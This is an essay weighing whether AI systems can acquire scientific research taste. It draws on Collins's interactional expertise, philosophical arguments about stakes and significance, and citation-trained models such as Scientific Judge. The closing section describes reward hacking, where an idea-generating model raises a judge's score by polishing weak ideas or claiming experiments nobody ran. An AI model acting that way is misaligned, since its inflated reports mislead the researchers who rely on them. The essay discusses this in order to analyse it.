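Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, clarified the dispute by distinguishing how a community develops a language from how an individual learns it. A community's language depends on its members' bodies. Lions would not develop our word "chair", because their knees don't bend as ours do. But Collins suggested that a lion cub that could speak, raised among people, could learn to talk about chairs well. By the same reasoning, a language model would not need a body of its own to learn language from people who have bodies.

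Madeleine's case is inconclusive. Collins and Evans admit that Sacks's account of her is unreliable evidence for their purpose because he wrote it for a different one. Sacks also reported that her hands could feel normally, so she had more bodily experience than her lack of movement suggests. Collins and Evans expected tests on people blind from early childhood to expose a limit to learning through language, but they found no such limit. They have since accepted that some conditions present from birth may affect early brain development in ways that require changes to their theory. Madeleine and the people tested all had some bodily experience, so their cases can't show what a learner with none could achieve.

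### Whether a language model is in Collins's position

A language model also learns about a practice without doing it, and Collins's results seem to suggest that this could be enough. His own answer has changed with the technology. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), he argued in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), published before fluent chatbots, that deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) recognises patterns from precedents but does not acquire social understanding. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he granted that newer systems had the potential to keep up with changing human knowledge. This was a substantial concession, because change was one of his main reasons for thinking that collective knowledge is hard for machines to acquire.

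Collins now argues, with Thorne, that language models miss the early, spoken stage of science, when new ideas start in conversation and a group discards most of them before anyone writes about them. Collins and Thorne imagine a model that listens to gravitational-wave physicists as Collins did. They think it would gain some understanding but still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. But Collins lacks one too, and he scored 25 on the test to the specialists' 27. So the apprenticeship must either matter little or matter mainly for judgements the test did not cover.

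Judging colleagues may be one of these. When the first gravitational-wave signal arrived in September 2015, Collins was no longer in close touch with the field. He roughly knew only 20 of the 45 people whose emails he saved from the first two days, and estimated that he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. When he told a physicist that one argument seemed very weird, the physicist replied that it was perhaps not so weird considering who had made it. Collins could no longer make such allowances himself, and he thought it would take years to relearn how.

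Collins's technical knowledge had also gone out of date. In the 2015 test, he thought the specialists were wrong about why a detector should be underground. He remembered a concern about changes in air density, but physicists had since decided that seismic ripples in the ground were the serious problem. He blamed his loss of contact with the community. But he also quotes a 2011 review article that gives the newer explanation, so reading would have been enough to correct him.

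In April 2025, Collins and Thorne also gave 20 language models a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original problem, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, two containing goats and one a car. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch, which raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In the new version, the players had survived an apocalypse. All 20 models calculated the chances correctly but still treated the car as the better prize, so they recommended switching. All ten people whose answers the researchers kept considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car, in which case the contestant should usually not switch.

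The result is striking, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers first explained the standard puzzle to the human participants, and they discarded four of the 14 human replies. The models are also old. Collins and Thorne predicted that later models would solve the puzzle within a year or two because people would have discussed it in writing. But we would expect the same improvement if models were getting better at reasoning. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to keep inventing puzzles that nobody has discussed.

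In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave several models a task closer to research, which was to write a paper on a supposed LIGO detection of a 1,000-solar-mass black hole merging with a 10-solar-mass neutron star. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none noticed that the signal's frequency would be too low for LIGO's search. This was poor experimental judgement, but it is weak evidence that models need access to private conversations, because the mass limit is in the published literature. The models also hadn't been asked to check whether the detection was possible.

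Collins and Thorne expect machines to fail more in some fields than in others. They call a science "hypernormal" when its researchers agree so fully on assumptions and methods that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. They give molecular biology as an example and see no reason why machines should not contribute there. They also say their arguments can't rule out unforeseeable developments. Their position is therefore closer to saying that machines cannot yet have research taste than that they never could, and it applies most strongly to questions that a community is only beginning to discuss.

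### Imitating a practice or belonging to it

In Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, David Leslie, who leads research on ethics and responsible innovation at London's Alan Turing Institute, distinguishes the "full-blown shared practice of science" from what a computational system does. He describes science as a continuing process of interpretation and negotiation that depends on researchers' values and biases, and says a predictive model captures only a small part of it. Such a model also learns from a record shaped by injustice, in which some people never got to do science and some questions went unanswered.

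The last point matters for problem selection because a model that learns only from past choices may repeat their omissions. But human researchers learn from the same history, and belonging to a community can make its omissions harder to notice. Leslie's objection is a reason to worry about relying on the record, but it doesn't show that members of the community will choose better.

An obvious reply to Leslie is that AI systems have started to take part. Researchers who work with agents now exchange results with them daily and correct them much as they would a junior colleague. AI-written papers have also entered peer review. Undark reports that conference reviewers who did not know the author was a machine accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute, although people had contributed to the papers to varying degrees.

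That acceptance resembles Collins's success in the imitation game and has a similar limitation. Double-blind review hides who wrote a paper, and physicists used that information when they ignored Weber. The review tests whether a contribution looks competent to members of a field, but not whether they would trust its author's opinion about what to do next.

Daily exchanges are better evidence of participation, but how much they teach the agent depends on what it retains. A doctoral student who hears that an experiment was pointless will usually choose differently next month. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so the same correction may affect only the current conversation, though developers can build the system to store corrections or later train the model on them. To count as a member of the community, the agent would also need researchers to include it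 in conversations about half-formed ideas and sometimes change their plans because of its objections, as physicists do with one another.

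## The view that judging importance requires something at stake

An agent could join in every conversation in a laboratory, and even persuade its colleagues to change their plans, without anything mattering to it. Some philosophers think that such an agent still couldn't judge which research is important. Their argument is mainly about the weighting part of taste, and in outline it goes like this:

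1. Science could look for endlessly many truths.
2. Which truths are significant depends on someone's interests.
3. Only beings for whom things can go well or badly have interests.
4. Present machines are not such beings.
5. Present machines can therefore report what people find significant, but they can't judge it.

The argument combines the work of several writers, some of whom never discussed machines.

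### Endless truths and limited interests

The German sociologist Max Weber argued in a 1904 essay on objectivity in social science that nobody can describe even one event completely, because its features and causes are endless. Scholars study the few that bear on something people value, a connection he called "value relevance". Values affect what scholars study but not what they find, so a historian who studies the French Revolution because she cares about liberty still has to get the dates right. In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave in 1917, Weber said that scientists in every field assume their results are worth knowing and can't prove this by the field's own methods. Doctors, for example, assume that they should preserve life.

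Weber's 1904 essay was about history and society, but natural scientists face the same excess of truths. A laboratory with 1,000 objects contains 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 distances between pairs of objects. Someone could measure them all, but no journal would publish the results. Defining a significant truth as one that leads to many others doesn't help, because these distances lead to any number of sums and averages that are just as dull.

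The philosopher Philip Kitcher applied the point to the whole of science in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). Longino writes in *Science and the Common Good* that Kitcher's main departure from his earlier views was to reject a single standard of scientific significance. A Carnegie Council review of the book describes his comparison between science and maps. A hiker's map and a pilot's chart of the same valley can both be accurate but show different things, because hikers and pilots want different things. Similarly, Kitcher thought, scientists work on questions that are "significant for people at a particular stage in the evolution of human culture". He still held that the most successful theories are approximately correct. He also counted curiosity among the interests that make a question significant, since otherwise cosmology and palaeontology would be hard to justify.

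Kitcher's account makes significance relative to somebody's interests, but it doesn't follow that whoever judges significance must share those interests or have any of their own. For example, a cartographer who never leaves the office can make a good map for hikers.

### Kuhn on values in science

Interests also play a role after scientists have chosen a question. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), Kuhn listed five standard criteria for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in suggesting new findings. He thought scientists share these criteria, which often conflict, but can legitimately disagree about how to apply them.

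In eighteenth-century chemistry, for example, the oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances in reactions. Chemists had scarcely tried to explain these weights with the older phlogiston theory, but it could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. A chemist who wanted the more accurate theory had to decide which kind of accuracy mattered more. Astronomers had a similar problem with simplicity. Copernicus needed one circle per planet to explain the broad features of planetary motion, and Ptolemy needed two, but calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system.

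Kuhn concluded that the criteria work as values that influence a choice, not as rules that dictate it, and that a scientist's biography and personality help to settle what the criteria leave open. He thought the resulting variation among scientists was useful. If they all followed one procedure, they would all abandon a theory at the same moment, or all keep it, and nobody would develop the alternative. This is a reason to worry about thousands of laboratories taking advice from a single AI system, but it doesn't show that the adviser needs a stake, because developers could make different copies weigh the criteria differently.

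In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, the philosopher John Norton objects to calling criteria such as simplicity "values". Two people can hold opposite values without either being mistaken, so the word suggests that scientists choose their criteria freely. If simplicity is a good guide in some fields because of facts about those fields, a machine could learn how far to trust it from the record of which theories succeeded. Some of what looks like weighing criteria would then be forecasting which theories will succeed, but no one could learn from those forecasts whether to study malaria or black holes.

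### Computers that don't care

The American philosopher John Haugeland extended the argument to machines in *Understanding natural language* (1979), complaining that computers don't give a damn. In one of his examples, reproduced in Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a friend had a pet white rat that followed her around campus. A dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans, pulled out the rat and won a round of applause. German has several words for "sheepish", some closer to "stupid" and others closer to "bashful". Haugeland argued that a translator could pick the right one only by appreciating her embarrassment, and that only a being with a sense of itself could do that.

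This has failed as a prediction about performance. Language models can explain why the story is funny and choose a German word for "bashful", and few people would say the models have ever been embarrassed. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) defends a different part of his view, that caring and the capacity to take responsibility are what make understanding possible at all. On this reading, a machine couldn't understand everything else first and have caring added later. Correct translations don't refute this claim, but for the same reason the claim no longer predicts which translations a machine will get wrong.

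Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, developed a similar distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a summary of a talk on the subject, he uses "reckoning" for the calculation that computers excel at, and defines judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" that suits the situation. He expected reckoning systems to change the world, but thought nothing in AI as then conceived came close to judgement.

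Smith's reason is that a reckoning system doesn't hold its representations accountable to the world. Lucy Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes his example of a computer told to copy a file to a USB stick. Just before it does, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file anyway, because it can't distinguish the particular stick from the description "what is in the drive". A scientist needs this distinction constantly, for example when a tube labelled "purified protein" may contain something else.

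The trickster's identical-looking stick would fool most people, but a program that checked serial numbers would catch the swap. Smith could reply that a person who learned of the swap would see that the file had gone to the wrong place and would mind. But checking and minding are different abilities, and engineers can build checks. Keer finds it hard to tell what Smith means by judgement, because Smith uses the word both for taking objects to be objects and for something like wisdom or even virtue. The first is a skill that researchers could test, and it belongs largely to experimental taste, but the argument from stakes depends on something closer to the second.

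### Staying alive as the source of relevance

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, give a biological account of why things matter to some beings and not to others. A living cell makes its own parts, and the parts keep the cell going. An enzyme, for example, controls a reaction that the cell depends on, and the cell has to keep making the enzyme. If this cycle breaks down, the cell dies, so the cell has a minimal standard of its own, by which whatever keeps it alive is good for it. Jaeger and colleagues call goals that arise this way intrinsic, and a machine's purposes extrinsic because people impose them. They argue that a system that wants nothing can't find anything relevant, and that motivation ultimately comes from being fragile and mortal.

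Jaeger and colleagues also argue that no algorithm could completely capture how organisms find what is relevant. They distinguish a "small world", in which someone has defined every problem in advance, from the "large world" that organisms live in. Before a program can search for the best action, it needs a set of possible actions and features to search through. Choosing that set is a further search that needs its own set, which starts a regress like the one Dreyfus described. Nobody can list beforehand all the features that might matter, and they share no property by which a program could recognise them. Since organisms do cope with the large world, they conclude that organisms can't do so by computation alone.

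Their premises show at most that no formal method could find everything relevant in every situation. Human researchers can't do that either. Several scientists had noticed moulds stopping the growth of bacteria before Alexander Fleming did in 1928, but none of them turned the observation into a widely used drug. An algorithm might match human researchers without solving the problem completely. Dreyfus later accepted that neural networks escape his version of the regress. Jaeger and colleagues answer that people still frame the problem for a learning system, though less directly. But evolution and upbringing do much the same for people. Jaeger and colleagues also accept that algorithms can superficially mimic the process, and a laboratory choosing projects would mostly want to know how good the mimicry can get.

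They also find relevance in every organism, even bacteria, which have their lives at stake but have no research taste. Something else must turn a concern with staying alive into an interest in black holes. It might be language, training and shared examples, which a machine can partly acquire.

### Judging an illness from the outside

People often judge the importance of things that have never happened to them. A male doctor can see that pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, deserves more research. Health economists rely on this ability when they measure how bad illnesses are. One common method, the time trade-off, asks people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a given condition. Someone who answers seven gives the condition a value of 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7, so a treatment that restored full health for those ten years would be worth three extra years of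 healthy life. Many health systems use values from the general public, most of whom can only imagine the condition.

People who have a condition often rate life with it higher than the public does, partly because they have adapted to it. Experience therefore changes the judgement, but may not always improve it. A patient may know better what daily life is like, or may have stopped noticing what the condition took away.

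Defenders of the argument from stakes can reply that a judge must have had something go badly, but not necessarily this particular illness, and that the public has known pain, fear and loss. This answers the example but makes it less clear what having a stake contributes. It might teach a judge how bad things are, but the word ratings in the study by Xu and colleagues suggest that text conveys a good deal of that. It might also motivate a judge to get the answer right. Developers can penalise a machine's errors without giving it a motive, although a motive could still help in situations that the training didn't cover.

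The remaining possibility is the constitution reading, which holds that a ranking is a judgement only if whoever makes it has something at stake. A doctor who calls a disease terrible is doing more than predicting what other people will say about it, even if funders would choose the same projects using a machine's identical ranking.

### Weights that someone else supplies

A laboratory director can tell a machine how much weight to put on practical benefit and how much on understanding. Developers can also train it to infer these weights from people's choices. In either case, the machine might rank projects correctly by the laboratory's standards without having any standards of its own.

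One reply is that these weights are borrowed, but so are those of a doctoral student who adopts a supervisor's priorities or an official who applies a minister's, and people don't usually conclude that either is incapable of judgement. A defender of the view can point out that the student could come to reject the supervisor's priorities because of what she cares about, unlike a system that follows whatever instructions it is given. This difference is real, but it concerns who can revise the weights, not how well someone applies them.

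A more practical reply is that instructions run out. An order to give accuracy a weight of 0.4 would not have told an eighteenth-century chemist which kind of accuracy to prefer. Even complete rankings on every criterion may not be enough. Suppose that a laboratory compares three projects:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical benefit | A | B | C |
| Understanding | B | C | A |
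| Speed | C | A | B |

Project A beats B on two criteria out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so counting criteria produces a circle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of trouble is general. With at least three options, no rule can turn several rankings into one overall ranking while meeting four conditions:

- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- It ranks one option above another whenever all the criteria do.
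- It compares any two options using only how each criterion orders those two.
- It doesn't let a single criterion always decide.

As *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* explains, the philosopher Samir Okasha applied this theorem to Kuhn's criteria and concluded that they can't determine a choice of theory at all.

Laboratories can escape the circle by recording how much better one project is than another, not only which is better. They then have to decide how many points of understanding are worth one point of practical benefit. Caring about the outcome gives people a reason to settle on a number, but Arrow's theorem still applies to them. Caring also doesn't guarantee that they agree, since the chemists all cared about chemistry and still chose differently.

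Defenders of this view are right that judgments of importance can't all be borrowed. If every laboratory took its judgments from machines, and the machines took theirs from records of what people used to want, nobody would be updating the records. There is nothing to record unless someone cares. But that person doesn't have to be the one who ranks the projects, so the point supports only the loose form of the necessity reading.

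### Machines with goals of their own

The claim that present machines have nothing at stake might also stop being true. A writer in Epoché Magazine (2023), drawing on Haugeland and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, suggests that "with enough time, we might make computers give a damn" by making them more responsive to limits such as time and finitude. Jaeger and colleagues, however, think motivation imposed from outside can only mimic real motivation.

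One objection is that people didn't choose their basic drives either, since natural selection gave them hunger and fear. Jaeger and colleagues can answer that their argument depends on how an organism works now, not on where its drives came from. An animal must constantly rebuild the body it uses to pursue its goals, or it dies, whereas a language model's parameters stay in storage whether or not its answers are good. This answer excludes today's language models but not every artificial system. A robot that had to find its own energy and manufacture its own parts would come much closer to having something at stake.

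A machine with its own survival at stake would not necessarily be a better judge of research. Significance in Kitcher's sense means significance for people. A robot whose survival depended on electricity might rank better batteries above a malaria vaccine, and it would be right from its own point of view. To be useful to a medical charity, it would also have to care about people, and caring about itself might interfere with that. Research funders exclude reviewers who stand to gain from a decision because a personal stake tends to distort judgement.

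Defenders would distinguish standing to gain from being able to care, and Smith does call judgement dispassionate. Ellison Carter, who works on environmental health, argues more firmly for involvement. In *Taste and the End of Scarcity*, she rejects Immanuel Kant's idea that a judgement of taste is disinterested, at least for engineering, where the choices affect people and ecosystems. Her example is a researcher telling a community about a health risk. A technically perfect report fails if the people at risk can't understand it, and so does a report so simple that it distorts the finding. Carter thinks that no single measure captures the right balance, and that people learn to find it partly through feedback from those affected. Developers can give a machine such feedback too, so her account supports listening to the community more directly than having a stake oneself.

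### Competence and authority

Even if a machine could perfectly predict which research fully informed people would choose, people might still have good reasons to make the choice themselves. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund imagined asking an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a perfect opinion poll would not entitle the pollster to appoint a government.

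Kitcher's own proposal supports this point less than one might expect. He called science "well-ordered" when its research agenda and applications, though not its methods, reflect democratic deliberation. *Science's Social Responsibility*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, presents this as a middle way between "elitism" and a "vulgar democracy" in which policy follows whatever citizens prefer. Kitcher imagined representatives who learn about the science and one another's needs, then revise their preferences. He didn't require anyone to hold these discussions, only that science match the result they would produce. A machine that predicted the result perfectly could therefore make science well-ordered by Kitcher's standard without consulting anyone.

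The case for human authority has to rest on something else, such as accountability. If a funder neglects a disease for twenty years, patients can demand an explanation and voters can replace the people responsible. A machine that made the same choice would lose nothing, and officials might blame it to avoid responsibility themselves. Stevance, an astronomer, has to delegate because her sky survey, ATLAS, covers about a billion bright sources, and comparing one night's images by eye would take her a year. In *Computers can help us to do science*, she argues that scientists still have a duty of care to present and future colleagues, and should ask how each use of AI will affect the legacy of their findings. For instance, a laboratory that relied on a company's AI agent could lose years of publicly funded work if the company changed or withdrew the model.

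Another source of this view is a concern for legitimacy. Taxpayers fund much research and may bear its risks, and they have more reason to accept a decision they could have contested. Carter asks "for whom?" a choice is good, and follows the philosopher Hannah Arendt in holding that people should consider a judgement from others' standpoints and test it in public. Correctly predicting what the public would say doesn't give people the chance to say it themselves or to change their minds while listening to others.

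These reasons have limits. A mathematician choosing a conjecture doesn't need anyone's consent. Where consent does matter, a public funder could authorise a machine to choose projects within a budget and keep the power to overrule it, as it now does with committees of experts. If the machine chose much better than the committee, insisting on human choice would delay treatments and harm patients. Estlund's question applies to a brilliant human scientist as much as to a machine, so it can't show that machines lack research taste.

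### Work that people value because a person did it

People might also want human judgement for its own sake. The economist Alex Imas explores this idea in general terms in *What will be scarce?*. He describes a "relational sector" of goods and services for which human involvement is part of the value, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and handmade clothes. He argues that as automation makes ordinary products cheap and people get richer, they will spend a growing share of their money on these, though he doesn't claim that workers' overall share of income will rise.

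Part of Imas's evidence comes from experiments on exclusivity. In one, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group could not get it. In another, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-generated one. Imas suggests that AI involvement makes an object seem easy to reproduce, however few copies exist.

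The economist Philip Trammell doubts that this preference will keep human work important in the long run. In a comment on the essay, he points out that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages but spend almost none of their income on human performers. He thinks this is mostly because inventors keep producing new products that don't need a human touch.

Imas doesn't discuss research, and exclusivity applies poorly to it because anyone can use a published result. A patient who takes a new drug has little reason to care whether a person or a machine chose the research project behind it. Relational value is more plausible where people want to take part in finding something out, or want to hear a historian's own view of why a period matters. Chess has survived in this way, since people still play each other and watch human champions even though computers have played better than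 any human for years.

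## The view that taste is prediction, learnable from records and results

Chess programs overtook human players without enjoying the game or having a stake in the result. Some AI researchers expect programs to overtake people in research taste in the same way. They think a researcher with good taste has learned to predict which projects will succeed, mostly from how earlier projects turned out. If so, a machine could learn to make the same predictions from millions of papers and thousands of its own experiments.

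### How little feedback a researcher gets

A researcher who finishes two projects a year for thirty years has only sixty results to learn from, and many of them arrive late. In the invented example of the medical laboratory, with equal weights, Project B became the better choice once its chance of success rose above about 0.33. Suppose she has tried 30 projects like B and six succeeded. Her best estimate of the chance is 0.2, with a standard error (the typical size of an error due to luck) of

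√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.07

A true chance of 0.33 is less than two standard errors from her estimate, so she can't be confident that rejecting B is right. A machine's estimate from records of 3,000 similar projects would have a standard error of about 0.007.

Researchers can get more feedback by asking other people to judge their ideas. *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), by the AI researcher Chris Olah, collects ways of doing this. In the first, a researcher lists ideas and asks a respected mentor to rate each one. Olah thought such feedback was generally worse than the feedback from carrying out an idea, but that people could get orders of magnitude more of it. Michael Rowe of the University of Lincoln, in his note *Research taste*, similarly describes taste as judgement that people refine through practice, reflection and honest assessment of outcomes. Some AI researchers go further and compare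 their gut feelings about a project to the output of a neural network trained on years of feedback.

A machine could get a version of each kind of feedback. But these accounts are personal impressions. Olah thought his own taste had improved, though he added that he was hardly an expert. He also advised people not to force themselves to work on something they don't find exciting, because they would be much less effective. Excitement here helps people do the work rather than judge whether it is important.

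Counting projects also understates how much people learn from each one. Someone who has spent a year on a failed experiment usually knows a good deal about why it failed. A record of which of two papers was cited more contains only one yes-or-no fact, so a machine may need far more examples to learn as much.

### Learning from results

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that machines will eventually learn mostly from their own results. Both are leading researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They accept that imitating people can make a machine competent at many things, but doubt that imitation alone can take it much further, because new theorems and scientific breakthroughs are not in the existing data. They use "experience" to mean data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment.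 A program that runs experiments has experience in this sense, whether or not anything matters to it.

Silver and Sutton distinguish two kinds of reward. At present, an AI system's reward may come from an expert who judges its proposed experiment before anyone has run it. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement, and argue that it limits the system to strategies the expert can appreciate. A "grounded" reward depends on the experiment's result, such as the measured strength of a new material. The two also want agents to keep learning for years, so that an agent could take steps that bring no immediate benefit, as choosing a research problem often requires.

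Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, the checker tested only whether a proof was valid, not whether the theorem was worth proving, and people had set the Olympiad problems. Experience is also much harder to gather in most sciences, since nobody can run a hundred million drug trials, for example. The argument is therefore strongest for experimental taste in fields where an agent can run its experiments on a computer.

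Silver and Sutton also leave the choice of goals to people. They suggest that a user could state a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network could turn it into a combination of measurements, such as heart rate and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would help correct the combination. The agent would learn to forecast from results, but people would still supply much of the weighting.

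### Learning from citations

Until machines can run enough experiments of their own, the published record is a much larger source of feedback. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations from that record to train one model to compare papers and another to propose ideas. They define the impact of a paper *p* as the total number of citations it can be expected to receive:

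I(*p*) = lim (*N* → ∞) Σ E[*c*ₜ(*p*)], summed from *t* = 1 to *N*

where *c*ₜ(*p*) is the number of new citations in year *t* and E means the expected value. Nobody can observe this total, so they used the citations that papers had received so far.

Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others. Tong and colleagues therefore paired preprints from the same subfield and a similar date. They kept a pair only if the citation counts, *c*ₕ for the higher and *c*ₗ for the lower, met two conditions:

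*c*ₕ − *c*ₗ ≥ 8 and (*c*ₕ − *c*ₗ) ÷ *c*ₕ ≥ 0.3

A pair of papers with 30 and 20 citations qualifies because the difference is 10, about 0.33 of the higher count, but a pair with 100 and 80 doesn't because the difference is only 0.2 of the higher count. Pairing papers this way produced 720,341 training pairs, about 83% of them from physics.

The first model, called Scientific Judge, reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, reasons in writing and names the one it predicts has more citations. During training it answers each question eight times. An answer earns a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group:

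*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose six of the eight answers are right. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets *A* = 0.25 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 0.58 and each wrong one gets −0.75 ÷ 0.43 ≈ −1.73. If only two are right, each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The program makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and the others less likely, so a rare success on a hard pair has a large effect. If all eight answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that pair.

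A limit prevents the model from changing too much at once. If *ρ* is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, and *ρ*′ is *ρ* restricted to the range from 0.80 to 1.25, training aims to increase the smaller of *ρA* and *ρ*′*A*. For a good answer, this quantity stops increasing once the answer becomes 1.25 times as likely in one round of updates. A penalty also helps keep the model close to its original version.

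The second model, Scientific Thinker, reads a highly cited paper and proposes eight follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. Scientific Judge compares every pair of ideas, making 28 comparisons in all. An idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins, so an idea with five wins gets 5 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.71. These rewards are then used in training as before. The average reward in a group is always 0.5, so eight poor ideas get the same total as eight brilliant ones. The model therefore learns which of its own ideas the judge ranks higher, but not whether any of them is good enough to pursue.

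### What the two models learned

Tong and colleagues tested several judges. The table shows how often the best one, which they built from the open model Qwen3-30B, chose correctly before and after training.

| Test | Pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers similar to the training set | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Scores from conference peer review | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
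| Attention online and in the news | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

A choice counted as correct only if the model made it again when the papers appeared in the opposite order, so random guessing would score 25%. The smallest model scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% afterwards. Its first score may have been so low because it often chose by position, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to ignore the order.

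The better models clearly learned more than that. A judge trained only on computer science also improved on mathematics and physics. To test whether the judge was relying on famous names, Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic, from the same quarter and subfield. They also compared papers on closely related topics. The two main judges improved by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points in these tests. The best judge improved by 11.9 points on papers that came out after its original model, which therefore can't have been trained on them.

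These tests used fairly easy pairs, usually easier than a choice between two promising projects. In the main test, the more cited paper in each pair had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. The peer-review test used only papers near the top and bottom of the ratings, and left out many on which reviewers disagreed.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model without this special training, scored 81.6% on the main test, about the same as the best judge. It may have seen some of the papers or their citation counts. Even so, its score suggests that a general model can learn much of this ability without specific training on citations.

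The evidence for Scientific Thinker is weaker. A panel of three language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version for 81.5% of 200 test papers. When Tong and colleagues used an ordinary language model as the judge during training, the figure was still 73.0%, so training the judge on citations added only 8.5 percentage points, although it added 12.5 for papers from later months. The panel also judged which idea would get more citations, just as Scientific Judge had during training. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the result shows only that models can be trained to produce ideas that other models prefer.

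### TastyBench and the models that followed

An earlier test, TastyBench, found much less ability. Released in December 2025, it used 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models. TastyBench measured how fast each paper gained citations by fitting a straight line to its running citation total over the first 15 months. A language model then reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results. Other models chose between pairs of ideas, and the researchers turned these choices into a ranking to compare with the ranking by citation speed.

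Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 predicted about equally badly, even when told exactly what to predict. Longer summaries of the methods didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with a correlation of 0.525, when it could read each paper's whole introduction and methods, which often discuss the results. The researchers treated that correlation as a rough minimum for superhuman taste and were confident that the models fell short of it. They were more cautious about calling the models worse than people. With only 38 papers, chance would typically produce correlations of around 0.16, positive or negative, so the test could easily miss a modest ability.

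Newer models, including GPT-5.4, have since overtaken all three. GPT-5.4 did well on the citation pairs, but it might still fail TastyBench. Tong and colleagues gave it full abstracts, which usually report results, and pairs with large differences in citations. TastyBench removed the results and used papers on one narrow topic, all with at least 20 citations. Its negative result is out of date as a description of the best models, but it is still a useful warning that recognising a successful paper is easier than recognising a promising plan.

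### Citations measure more than quality

A paper can collect citations because its authors are well known, it appeared in a prestigious journal or many people work on the topic. The comparison of papers by the same academic answers part of this objection, but two of her papers can still differ in their co-authors, publicity and how fashionable they are. Citations also mix the forecasting and weighting parts of taste. A method may be cited because it works unusually well or because the field cares about the problem, and a citation count doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

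Important work can take a long time to attract notice. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in 1866, and most biologists overlooked them until 1900. Tong and colleagues define impact over an unlimited future, but for the papers from 2025, they counted citations in July 2026. They acknowledge that a judge trained this way may undervalue papers that are slow to gather citations.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, add that citations don't exist yet when a reviewer has to judge an idea. They instead trained models on the standing of the journal that published each paper. The models read short research pitches, without methods or results, and sorted them into four tiers. In management, the best model was right for 59.2% of 120 pitches. The majority vote of 48 journal editors and editorial board members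 was right for 41.6% of the pitches where the vote wasn't tied. Eleven leading models without this training averaged 31.1%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Gong and colleagues conclude that publication records contain some of what Collins called collective tacit knowledge, which no individual reviewer can fully put into words. In support of this, a model trained to reason in writing before answering scored 40.3%, and one that learned directly from examples did much better. If they are right, a machine can learn some of a community's standards without joining its conversations.

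But the comparison with experts is less damaging to them than it looks. The "right" answer was the journal's tier, and journals also consider methods and results, which the experts couldn't see. The experts also hardly agreed on the tiers. The model had trained on 4,479 labelled pitches, so it had a much better chance of learning where the boundaries between tiers lay. When the task was to choose the better of two pitches, a trained model scored 84.3% and three leading models without special training scored between 74.0% and 78.7%. The untrained models therefore seem to have struggled mostly with placing the boundaries, which matters less to a laboratory that only has to rank its options.

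Gong and colleagues also found that standards had changed. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model with newer examples. Retraining can correct this, but only after the community has published work that reflects its new standards. Until then, Collins's worry about the early, spoken stage of science still applies.

### Learning to please the judge

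A reward model's score is a proxy for quality, so a model trained on it can learn to raise the score without improving its ideas. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways an idea-writing model might do this. It might describe a weak idea in polished language, repackage existing work or claim to have completed experiments that nobody ran. Tong and colleagues give an example of the last kind, which their model wrote before it had trained on the judge's scores. The abstract says that a new training method "significantly mitigates" a known problem, although the model had only just proposed the method. A judge trained on the abstracts of real papers may well reward such claims.

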